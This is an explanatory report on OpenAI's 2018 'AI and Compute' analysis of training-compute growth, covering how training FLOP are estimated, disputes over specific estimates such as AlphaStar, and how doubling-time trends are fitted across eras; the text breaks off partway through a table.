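# "AI and Compute": the growth of training compute and the case for large-scale engineering in AI research

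## What the 2018 analysis claimed

"AI and Compute" is a short analysis that OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, published on its website on 16 May 2018. Two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured how much computation went into training the largest AI systems and how fast that amount was growing. They found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. They compared this with Moore's law, the chip industry's long-standing two-year doubling, which would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same years.

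People have since used the figure to argue that AI may become much more capable soon, and that laboratories should run AI research as large-scale engineering, with big teams, big machines and ever bigger experiments. Amodei and Hernandez drew only the first of these conclusions, with several hedges.

### Training, inference and the units

The systems in the 2018 analysis are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), compares the output with the right answer, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this millions of times. Inference is the use of the finished network, for example to label a photograph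 or translate a sentence.

The 2018 analysis counts only the compute used to train models, not the compute used to run them. A single inference takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular service performs an enormous number of them. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez recalled that Google once worked out that if about a fifth of its searches came in by voice, it would have to double its data centres to run the speech model.

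The basic unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) Because training runs involve so many FLOP, Amodei and Hernandez used a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is an amount found by multiplying a rate by a time.

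AlexNet, the image-recognition network that begins the chart, took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training compute, estimates that the 2025 language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a billion times as much, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more.

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in every computer. The graphics processing unit (GPU) was first made for video games, which require computing many pixels at once. Neural networks require the same sort of arithmetic, with many identical, independent calculations. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) specifically for neural networks. According to *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, specialised chips such as GPUs and TPUs run AI programs tens or even thousands of times more efficiently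 than CPUs. The other way to get more computation is parallelism, which splits one training run across many chips working at the same time.

### The chart

OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots the training compute of fifteen systems, in petaflop/s-days, against their dates. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line to results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail for an estimate.

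AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin, after five or six days of training on two gaming GPUs. Hernandez later compared the machine to "somebody's souped-up gaming rig". AlphaGo Zero, at the other end of the range, is a 2017 program from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000 gives roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero. DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, is far from the trend line because it came after AlexNet but used about 200 times less compute.

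These are estimates of the operations the chips performed, which were well below the manufacturer's stated maximum. Amodei and Hernandez either counted the operations in a network's design or worked from the number of chips and the days of training. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, note that a quantity that doubles every *d* months goes through 12/*d* doublings in a year. It therefore grows each year by a factor of

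2^(12/*d*)

With *d* = 3.4, the exponent is about 3.5 and the factor is about 11.5. The headline figures are also consistent with each other. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which take 62 months at 3.4 months each, and that is about the time between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. The table lists a few relevant doubling times, including the current rate for leading language models from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and a longer-run estimate from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

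| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | Largest training runs from 2012, OpenAI's current headline | 11.5× | about 205,000× |
| 3.5 months | The same runs, original headline | 10.8× | about 145,000× |
| 5.2 months | Leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI | 5× | about 3,000× |
| 6 months | Notable systems from 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues | 4× | about 1,000× |
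| 18 months | Moore's law in its popular form | 1.6× | 10× |
| 24 months | Moore's law as Moore put it in 1975 | 1.4× | 5.7× |

### The correction

The original headline said that training compute had doubled every 3.5 months, and compared this with Moore's law, under which an 18-month doubling time would have given a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later changed the doubling times to 3.4 months and two years, and the Moore's law increase to sevenfold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves the original wording, and the trade publication Synced reported the original figures the day after OpenAI published them, in *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018).

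The first change is a matter of rounding. The caption under the original chart already gave the fitted doubling time as 3.43 months.

The second correction, which concerns Moore's law, is more substantive but also leaves the AI data unchanged. Gordon Moore, an engineer who later worked at Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he slowed the forecast to every two years in 1975. The industry cited a figure of 18 months for decades, but Moore insisted he had never said it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, and in practice the doubling has taken about 24 months. The correction therefore slightly widened the gap between Moore's law and the growth in AI compute. Moore's law also describes transistors on a chip, whereas the 2018 analysis counts operations in a whole training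 run, which can grow just because someone buys more chips.

### Four phases

Amodei and Hernandez divided their chart into four phases, mainly by how many chips researchers could use on one model.

Before 2012, few people used GPUs for machine learning, which made every result on the chart nearly impossible to achieve. From 2012 to 2014, few laboratories had the software or networking to train on many GPUs, so most of the large results came from 1 to 8 GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 teraflops (a teraflop here is 10^12 operations a second), for totals between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days.

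From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 teraflops, and total training compute rose to between 0.1 and 10 petaflop/s-days. Chips had become about five times faster, and researchers were using more than ten times as many. The standard way to divide the work was data parallelism, in which each chip processes a different batch of examples and the chips then combine their corrections to the parameters. Beyond some point, adding more chips hardly improves each correction. According to OpenAI, these diminishing returns meant that larger runs "had limited value".

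The last phase, 2016 to 2017, began when researchers found ways around that limit. They learned to train with much larger batches and adopted methods that can use almost any number of machines. In architecture search, a program trains thousands of candidate networks to find a good design. One search in the analysis trained 12,800 networks, and OpenAI estimated that it used 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days of compute on 800 GPUs over 28 days. In expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, a program plays games against itself, uses look-ahead search to find better moves than the network would pick alone, and trains the network on them. Thousands of games can run in parallel. TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped. Amodei and Hernandez gave no typical chip count for this phase and said the higher limits held "at least for some applications".

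### What they expected, and how firmly

Amodei and Hernandez thought several more years of growth possible if the economic incentive was there, and they gave several reasons. Start-ups were designing AI chips, and some promised large gains in efficiency within a year or two. The new forms of parallelism could in principle multiply one another, for instance if each network in an architecture search also trained on a very large batch. Money was not yet a limit either, since the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and companies already owned far more hardware for inference that they could use for training.

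"AI and Compute" also said that the growth in training compute would end because of the cost of parallelism and the physical limits on chip efficiency. It said it would be "a mistake to be confident" that the trend would stop in the short term. This forecast is much weaker than a prediction that the trend would continue, and a reader could accept it while giving the trend only even odds of continuing.

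Amodei and Hernandez named better algorithms, more data and more compute as the three inputs to AI progress. They tracked compute because it is the easiest to measure, and they cautioned that massive compute sometimes only exposes the faults of current algorithms. An appendix to the analysis lists important results that needed very little compute. The most striking in hindsight is "Attention is all you need", the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design used in most later language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

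"AI and Compute" argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing both the safety and the malicious use of AI immediately. A 2019 addendum extended the data back to 1959 and asked governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of it was becoming expensive.

### The argument, premise by premise

The 2018 analysis is mostly measurement, and the argument around it takes up a few sentences. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

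1. It is possible to measure the compute that goes into training an AI system.
2. In the largest training runs, that compute has grown exponentially.
3. The growth can continue, at least for some years.
4. The size of the largest single run is the number that matters, more than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre.
5. More training compute yields more capable systems.
6. So systems much more capable than today's may come soon, and it is worth preparing for them.

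The chart is relevant to the first two claims. The third rests on the reasons above. The fourth rests on Amodei and Hernandez's judgement that compute per model was the figure "most likely to correlate" with how powerful the best models are. They asserted the fifth for "many current domains", but the chart cannot support it because it shows only the number of operations used to train each system, not how well the system performed.

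Early critics questioned whether growth in compute was evidence of progress in AI. Will Knight, an editor at MIT Technology Review, told Synced that he was unsure whether capabilities would always advance in step with computing power. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, called that interpretation "totally backwards", arguing that researchers use whatever hardware they can get, so the chart showed how much was available to them. His objection was to treating the measurements as evidence about progress, not to the measurements themselves.

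Hernandez claimed less than many of his readers did. He told Koehler and colleagues in 2020 that the work had made clear that compute deserved attention and was very measurable, but not whether it mattered more than the other inputs. He described it as "a modest update" to his own expectations, towards faster progress, and did not think the case definitive. Garfinkel noted in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that people commonly took the data as a sign that extremely capable systems would arrive sooner. He also noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

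None of the six statements includes the conclusion about engineering. Even if more compute reliably makes better systems, it takes a separate argument to show that a laboratory should concentrate its people and money on a few enormous experiments. Amodei and Hernandez did not make that argument, though they attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, which hints at the importance of engineering. Their closing invitation to job applicants also mentioned infrastructure engineers.

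The case for large-scale engineering came mostly from outside the 2018 analysis, though some of the people who made it had contributed to the analysis. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company structure that would let it raise far more capital. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, along with new algorithms, and that OpenAI would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Koehler and colleagues list both men as contributors to "AI and Compute" in the reading list published with their interview. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues ended their own study of training compute by stressing "the strategic importance of hardware infrastructure and engineers".

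## How the compute in a training run is estimated

People mostly estimate training compute, although the first premise of the argument is that they can measure it. Software called a profiler can in principle count a chip's operations as they happen, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports that none of the profilers its staff tried could do this for a full training run. So researchers work from whatever the developer has published. They count operations or hardware time, the two methods OpenAI set out in an appendix to its 2018 analysis.

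### Counting operations

The first method needs a description of the network and its training data:

training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

The basic step in a neural network is a multiply-add, in which the computer multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations, which accounts for the factor of 2. This factor is easy to get wrong because some authors and profilers count a multiply-add as a single FLOP. OpenAI's appendix, for example, labels AlexNet's multiply-adds "GFLOPS" before doubling them.

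The factor of 3 covers one forward pass and one backward pass, with the backward pass taking about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For each layer, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass. The ratio is approximate because the first layer has no layer before it, so its backward pass takes less arithmetic, and because adjusting the parameters also takes some, though with large batches this happens rarely enough to ignore.

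AlexNet needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process one image, and its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, going through the whole set 90 times. That gives

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's total is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it started from less rounded numbers.

### Counting hardware time

If a paper says too little about the network, it may still say what hardware the developers used:

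training compute = number of chips × rated speed × training time × utilisation

AlexNet's two GPUs were GTX 580s, each with a rated speed of 1.58 teraflops. OpenAI took 5.5 days, the midpoint of the reported training time, and assumed a utilisation of 33%:

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

This is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% above the other estimate.

Utilisation is the least reliable term in the estimate. The rated speed applies only when every part of the chip is busy all the time, but real chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Amodei and Hernandez assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, based on their own experience, unless they had more specific information. Later measurements suggest that the GPU figure is reasonable but can be far off for a particular run. Epoch AI measured 30% to 75% in its own tests on single GPUs. For large language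 models, it lists reports of 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying hard to raise utilisation, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. An estimate that assumes 33% could therefore be off by nearly a factor of two because of this term alone.

### How far off the estimates can be

OpenAI estimated compute from operation counts for most systems on its chart and from hardware time for "a significant minority". The appendix gives both figures for five systems. Seq2Seq is a translation network, VGG recognises images, Deep Speech 2 transcribes speech, and the last row covers the search through 12,800 candidate networks.

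| System | Operation count (petaflop/s-days) | Hardware time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Architecture search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement is evidence that both are roughly right. Epoch AI ran the same check on several models and found that the two estimates differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. But the check is only possible for well-documented systems, and you would expect the large errors in poorly documented ones.

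The worst-documented point in OpenAI's appendix is probably Neural Machine Translation, Google's 2016 translation system. The published version trained on 96 GPUs for nine days, which at 33% utilisation comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI wanted to plot the version Google put into service, but had no such figures for it. It knew only that this version used between 100 and 1,000 times as much data and went through the data once instead of ten times, so the compute should be between 10 and 100 times as large. OpenAI took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, and plotted 79 petaflop/s-days.

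The geometric mean is a sensible estimate of the multiplier if all you have is a range covering a factor of ten. But over 95% of the plotted figure comes from that multiplier, and the true figure could be off by a factor of three in either direction even if the rest of the calculation is exact.

OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three only for systems from 2012 onwards. For the older systems in the 2019 addendum, it aimed for the right order of magnitude, since early computers varied a lot and many papers left out details of the machine. Sevilla and colleagues used the same two methods for their larger dataset. To see how much errors in the estimates affected the growth rate, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, refitted the trend, and repeated this a thousand times.

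Errors of this size change the 2018 trend only a little. If AlexNet's figure is three times too low and AlphaGo Zero's is three times too high, the true increase is about 33,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold, and the doubling time is 4.1 months instead of 3.4. If both errors go the other way, it is 2.9 months. The ratio between the two systems would have to be wrong by a factor of about 50,000 to bring the growth down to a two-year doubling. The choice of which models to plot can change the result much more than these errors do. The appendix has no worked calculation for AlphaGo Zero, which is a minor weakness because the 300,000-fold figure depends on it, but an error of a factor of three in either direction would not overturn the trend.

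### The shortcut for language models

For language models, the operation count reduces to a formula that needs only two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Text used twice in training counts twice toward D.

The 6 is the product of the earlier 2 and 3. In a transformer with N parameters, nearly every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass requires twice that, or about 4N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) uses this reasoning to estimate training compute at about 6N FLOP per token.

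GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is a good test because its developers published everything the formula needs. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing the FLOP count by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and 3,640 petaflop/s-days, using the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. The paper uses the same formula, so the match confirms only the arithmetic.

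The formula leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the network compares each token with others in the passage. Brown and colleagues ignored this part because it typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models they looked at. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted compute is about L/(12w) times the included compute, where L is the length of the passage in tokens and w is the width of the network, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a network 10,000 wide and passages of 2,000 tokens, that is under 2%. With passages of 100,000 tokens it would be over 80%, so leaving it out can greatly underestimate the compute used to train on very long documents.

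The formula can also overestimate compute, because some parameters sit in embedding tables, where the computer looks up a list of numbers for each token and does no arithmetic. The original 2017 transformer has about 213 million parameters, 62 million of them in such tables, and it trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP with all the parameters and 6.8 × 10^18 without the tables. The second figure is close to the 7.0 × 10^18 that Epoch AI gets by going through the network layer by layer. The choice hardly matters for GPT-3, because the tables hold a tiny share of its parameters.

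The bigger adjustment is for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. T5, a Google language model, has one half that reads the input and another that writes the output. Each token passes through only one half, so Brown and colleagues multiplied by 3 instead of 6. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the network sends each token to only a few of them. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, those that a given token uses. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The result is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, about 31 times too much.

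### A hard case: AlphaStar

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained a league of agents, each with its own neural network, by having them play one another. Commenters on an internet forum estimated the training compute from DeepMind's descriptions and got 2.4 × 10^24, 2 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, although all three were based on hardware time.

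The highest figure came from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that announced the program in January of that year. According to the post, the league ran for 14 days "using 16 TPUs for each agent", and one of its charts numbers the agents up to 600. A commenter called avturchin took this to mean that 600 agents were training at once by the end, or about 300 on average, and multiplied by 420 teraflops for each TPU. This calculation makes no allowance for utilisation. (In the later discussion, another commenter mistook the halving from 600 to 300 for a utilisation of 50%.)

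Alex Lyzhov thought this misread the post. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) and the comments below it, Lyzhov pointed out that new agents branched off from existing ones, which then stopped learning and served only as opponents. DeepMind's post does say that the original competitors "are frozen". On this reading, most of the 600 were saved copies, and DeepMind did not need the 9,600 TPUs that avturchin's sum implies.

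Lyzhov instead took the inputs from DeepMind's technical paper of late 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. The paper describes 12 agents, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, which together produced almost 900 players. These inputs give an estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP at 33% utilisation.

Another commenter then noticed that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards. A board holds four chips, and 420 teraflops is the speed of the whole board. Using the speed of a single chip reduces the total to 6 × 10^22.

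| Input | avturchin | Lyzhov | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents training at once | 300 on average | 12 | 12 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Speed per TPU | 420 teraflops | 420 teraflops | about 125 teraflops (implied) |
| Days | 14 | 44 | 44 |
| Utilisation | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Total FLOP | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 |

The lowest figure looks the best supported, though it assumes that Vinyals and colleagues meant chips when they wrote "TPUs". The first column describes a different training run from the other two, because DeepMind changed the program and retrained it during 2019. None of the totals includes the CPUs that ran thousands of simultaneous games of StarCraft.

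The choice affects whether AlphaStar fits the trend. The estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP puts it roughly on OpenAI's line, and avturchin concluded that the trend was continuing. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP, AlphaStar used less than half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which was more than a year older. The utilisation assumption explains only a factor of three of the 40-fold difference between the estimates. Most of the rest comes from different readings of what DeepMind meant by "agent" and "TPU".

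### Estimates without disclosure

DeepMind at least published the number of chips and days, but many leading developers now publish neither. OpenAI published GPT-3's parameters, tokens and total compute in a table. For GPT-4 it withheld the architecture, parameter count, hardware and training compute, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) recounts, and for later models it has released details bit by bit in launch posts, model pages and safety documents.

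*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 AI companies on what they make public, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. According to *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, a company only needs to report its compute to one significant figure and describe how it measured it to meet the index's standard. The index also found that the companies thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it.

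In the sample of 62 systems in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), all 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems have none. Anyone can download an open-weight model and count its parameters (N), so outsiders need to learn only D. Because the missing estimates are all for closed systems, a trend fitted to the remaining points over-represents developers who publish more. For the largest runs, this bias is a worse problem than the factor of two or three uncertainty in each estimate, because averaging over more models does not remove it.

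Researchers have to use indirect evidence to estimate the training compute of a closed model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes one method that uses benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Epoch AI collects models whose training compute and scores are both known, and for each benchmark fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would usually produce the closed model's score. To test the curves, it holds back some of the known scores and checks that the fitted values still make sense.

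Estimating a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores assumes that its developer gets about as much performance from each FLOP as other developers do. A company with better methods will seem to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study whether compute improves benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume that it does.

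For other models Epoch AI relies on press reports and leaks. Its figure for GPT-4 comes from second-hand reporting about how long training took and on what hardware. It labels each entry with a 90% confidence range:

| Label | 90% range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | Developer reports the total, or everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
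| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesswork, as with GPT-4 |

The top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom, so an estimate at the geometric midpoint could be off by a factor of up to 31 in either direction. If the compute of leading language models grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an error of 31 times equals just over two years of growth. Such an estimate is precise enough to place a model on a chart covering ten orders of magnitude, but not to determine which of two rival models from the same year used more compute.

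Another approach is to estimate how many chips a company has. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this capacity into chips. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware, Epoch divides each year's new capacity among Nvidia's chip models according to Nvidia's sales of each, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. It then divides that capacity by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server (1,275 watts for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024) and an allowance for other equipment. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

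A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, which is close to the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. In a leaked memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, but press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 at only 42% of OpenAI's.

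These ranges are narrow compared with a factor of 31, but they cover all of a company's chips, including those that serve its users and run its smaller experiments. At best they set an upper limit on the compute in a single training run. If 1.74 million H100s ran for 90 days at a third of their top rated speed, they would perform about 9 × 10^27 operations. The company has not disclosed how much of that capacity went into any one model.

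### Lower precision and reinforcement learning

That top speed is for numbers stored in 8 bits. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less exact but the arithmetic faster. In Epoch AI's survey of the hardware that researchers used in 2018, the average rated speed was about 9 teraflops with 32-bit numbers and 110 teraflops with 16-bit numbers.

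This can cause errors in estimates based on hardware time, because someone who assumes the wrong number format will use the wrong speed. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one GPU. Its developers did not report which format they used, and the assumed format alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Operation counts avoid this problem but don't account for precision. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment for precision either. An 8-bit operation in a recent model therefore counts for as much as a 32-bit operation in an old one, although it takes fewer resources and is less exact. Some of the growth in training compute comes from developers switching to lower-precision operations. Correcting for this would require a conversion rate between formats, and there is no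 obvious one, because the value of a less exact operation depends on how much it worsens the trained model, if at all.

Reinforcement learning changes the formula itself. In pretraining, the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its own answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which trains small models on chess puzzles, counts the cost per token like this:

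- 2N for the model to generate the answer, which takes one forward pass
- 2N for a frozen copy of the model to process the same answer, so that training can keep the new model from drifting too far from the old one
- 6N for the usual forward and backward passes that adjust the parameters

The total is 10N per token, or 8N for methods that don't use the frozen copy. The pretraining formula gives only 6N, so it would underestimate the compute by 40% in the first case and 25% in the second.

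A harder problem is estimating D, which is no longer the size of a dataset. It depends on how many problems the developer used, how many answers the model wrote for each, and how long the answers were. Outsiders rarely know these numbers for a closed model. Estimates from hardware time are also less reliable here. A model writes its answer one token at a time, which tends to leave chips waiting for memory, so utilisation figures from pretraining may be too high.

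How compute is counted now matters outside research, because governments use it to decide which AI systems need closer oversight. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that such rules need an agreed way of counting that is consistent across companies and hard to game. Without one, a developer just over a legal threshold could leave out the compute its model used to write practice answers and report a total just below it.

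## How fast compute has grown and where its eras divide

Published doubling times for training compute since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years. The analyses behind them use many of the same models, and errors in the individual estimates are too small to explain the spread. Most of the disagreement comes from which models researchers include and how they fit a line to them.

### Fitting a line

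A quantity that grows exponentially makes a straight line when you plot its logarithm against time. So the standard method is to take the logarithm of each model's training compute, plot it against the model's publication date, and fit

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

where C is training compute and t is the date in years. The fit picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. The slope b is in orders of magnitude a year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. A doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, which makes the doubling time 12 × 0.301 / b, or about 3.6 / b months. A slope of 1 means doubling every 3.6 months, and a slope of 0.6 means doubling every six.

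The formula for the slope shows why a few models can matter so much. Writing y for the logarithm of compute, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages,

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Each model's effect on the line's slope is proportional to how far its date is from the average date. An unusually large model makes the line steeper if it comes near the end of the period and flatter if it comes near the beginning. Near the middle, it has almost no effect on the slope.

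Researchers usually estimate a range for the slope with a method called the bootstrap. They draw a random sample from their data, allowing repeats, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the line again to this sample, repeat the process a thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 90% or 95% of the slopes. This range reflects the scatter of the points, but not uncertainty about whether they were the right points to use.

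The simplest fit uses only two models, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train in September 2012, and AlphaGo Zero took about 1,860 in October 2017, a little more than the rounded 300,000-fold increase implies. That is 18.3 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. The table keeps AlexNet as the starting model and changes only the final model.

| End point | Petaflop/s-days | Months since AlexNet | Doublings | Doubling time |
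|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 1,860 | 61 | 18.3 | 3.3 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3,640 | 92 | 19.3 | 4.8 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5.8 million | 154 | 29.9 | 5.2 months |

An error of a factor of three in Grok 4's compute would move the last figure by only about 0.3 months. The choice of end point matters much more because growth was so uneven. The record slightly less than doubled in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, then doubled every 5.8 months between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

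### The addendum: back to 1959

The 2018 analysis fitted one line to 15 systems, all from 2012 or later. In November 2019 Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added about ten older systems, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. They described two eras. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months from then on.

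The older two-year doubling time is fairly reliable, even though the estimates behind it are meant only to be accurate to an order of magnitude. It implies 26.5 doublings over 53 years. A tenfold error in either the first or last estimate would add or remove 3.3 doublings, which would put the doubling time between about 21 and 27 months.

Sastry and colleagues also concluded that "AI winters", the periods when interest and funding collapsed, had little effect on the compute used to train models, but the data is too thin to support that. It has about one system every five years, and a tenfold error in a compute estimate equals more than six years of growth at the old rate. If compute had stopped growing for five years during a winter, the chart might well look the same.

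### Did the trend end in 2018?

In the spring of 2021, Lyzhov added newer systems to OpenAI's chart, including GPT-3, AlphaStar and the Google chatbot Meena, and concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published the chart. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Sevilla and colleagues convert the 2018–2021 growth to a doubling time of more than two years.

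Lyzhov was right that training compute had fallen behind the 3.4-month doubling trend, and if anything understated the gap. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Extending a 3.4-month doubling from AlexNet puts the trend about 220 times above GPT-3 when that model came out, and well over 1,000 times above it by the spring of 2021. By July 2025 the trend reaches about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, about 40,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

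Training compute was still growing substantially, though. The largest known run became about 1,600 times bigger in the five years after GPT-3. Lyzhov's comparison also understates earlier growth because it starts from AlphaGo Zero, which was exceptionally large for its time. Google's 2016 translation system is another possible starting point. It used 79 petaflop/s-days, the most of any run before 2017 for which OpenAI worked out a figure in its appendix. From that system to GPT-3, compute doubled about every eight months, which means growth slowed by more than half.

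### Three eras

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues tried to settle the question with more data, collecting 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance by having more than 1,000 citations or important practical use. They used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to gather citations.

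They found three trends. The ranges in the table are 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Group | Models | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
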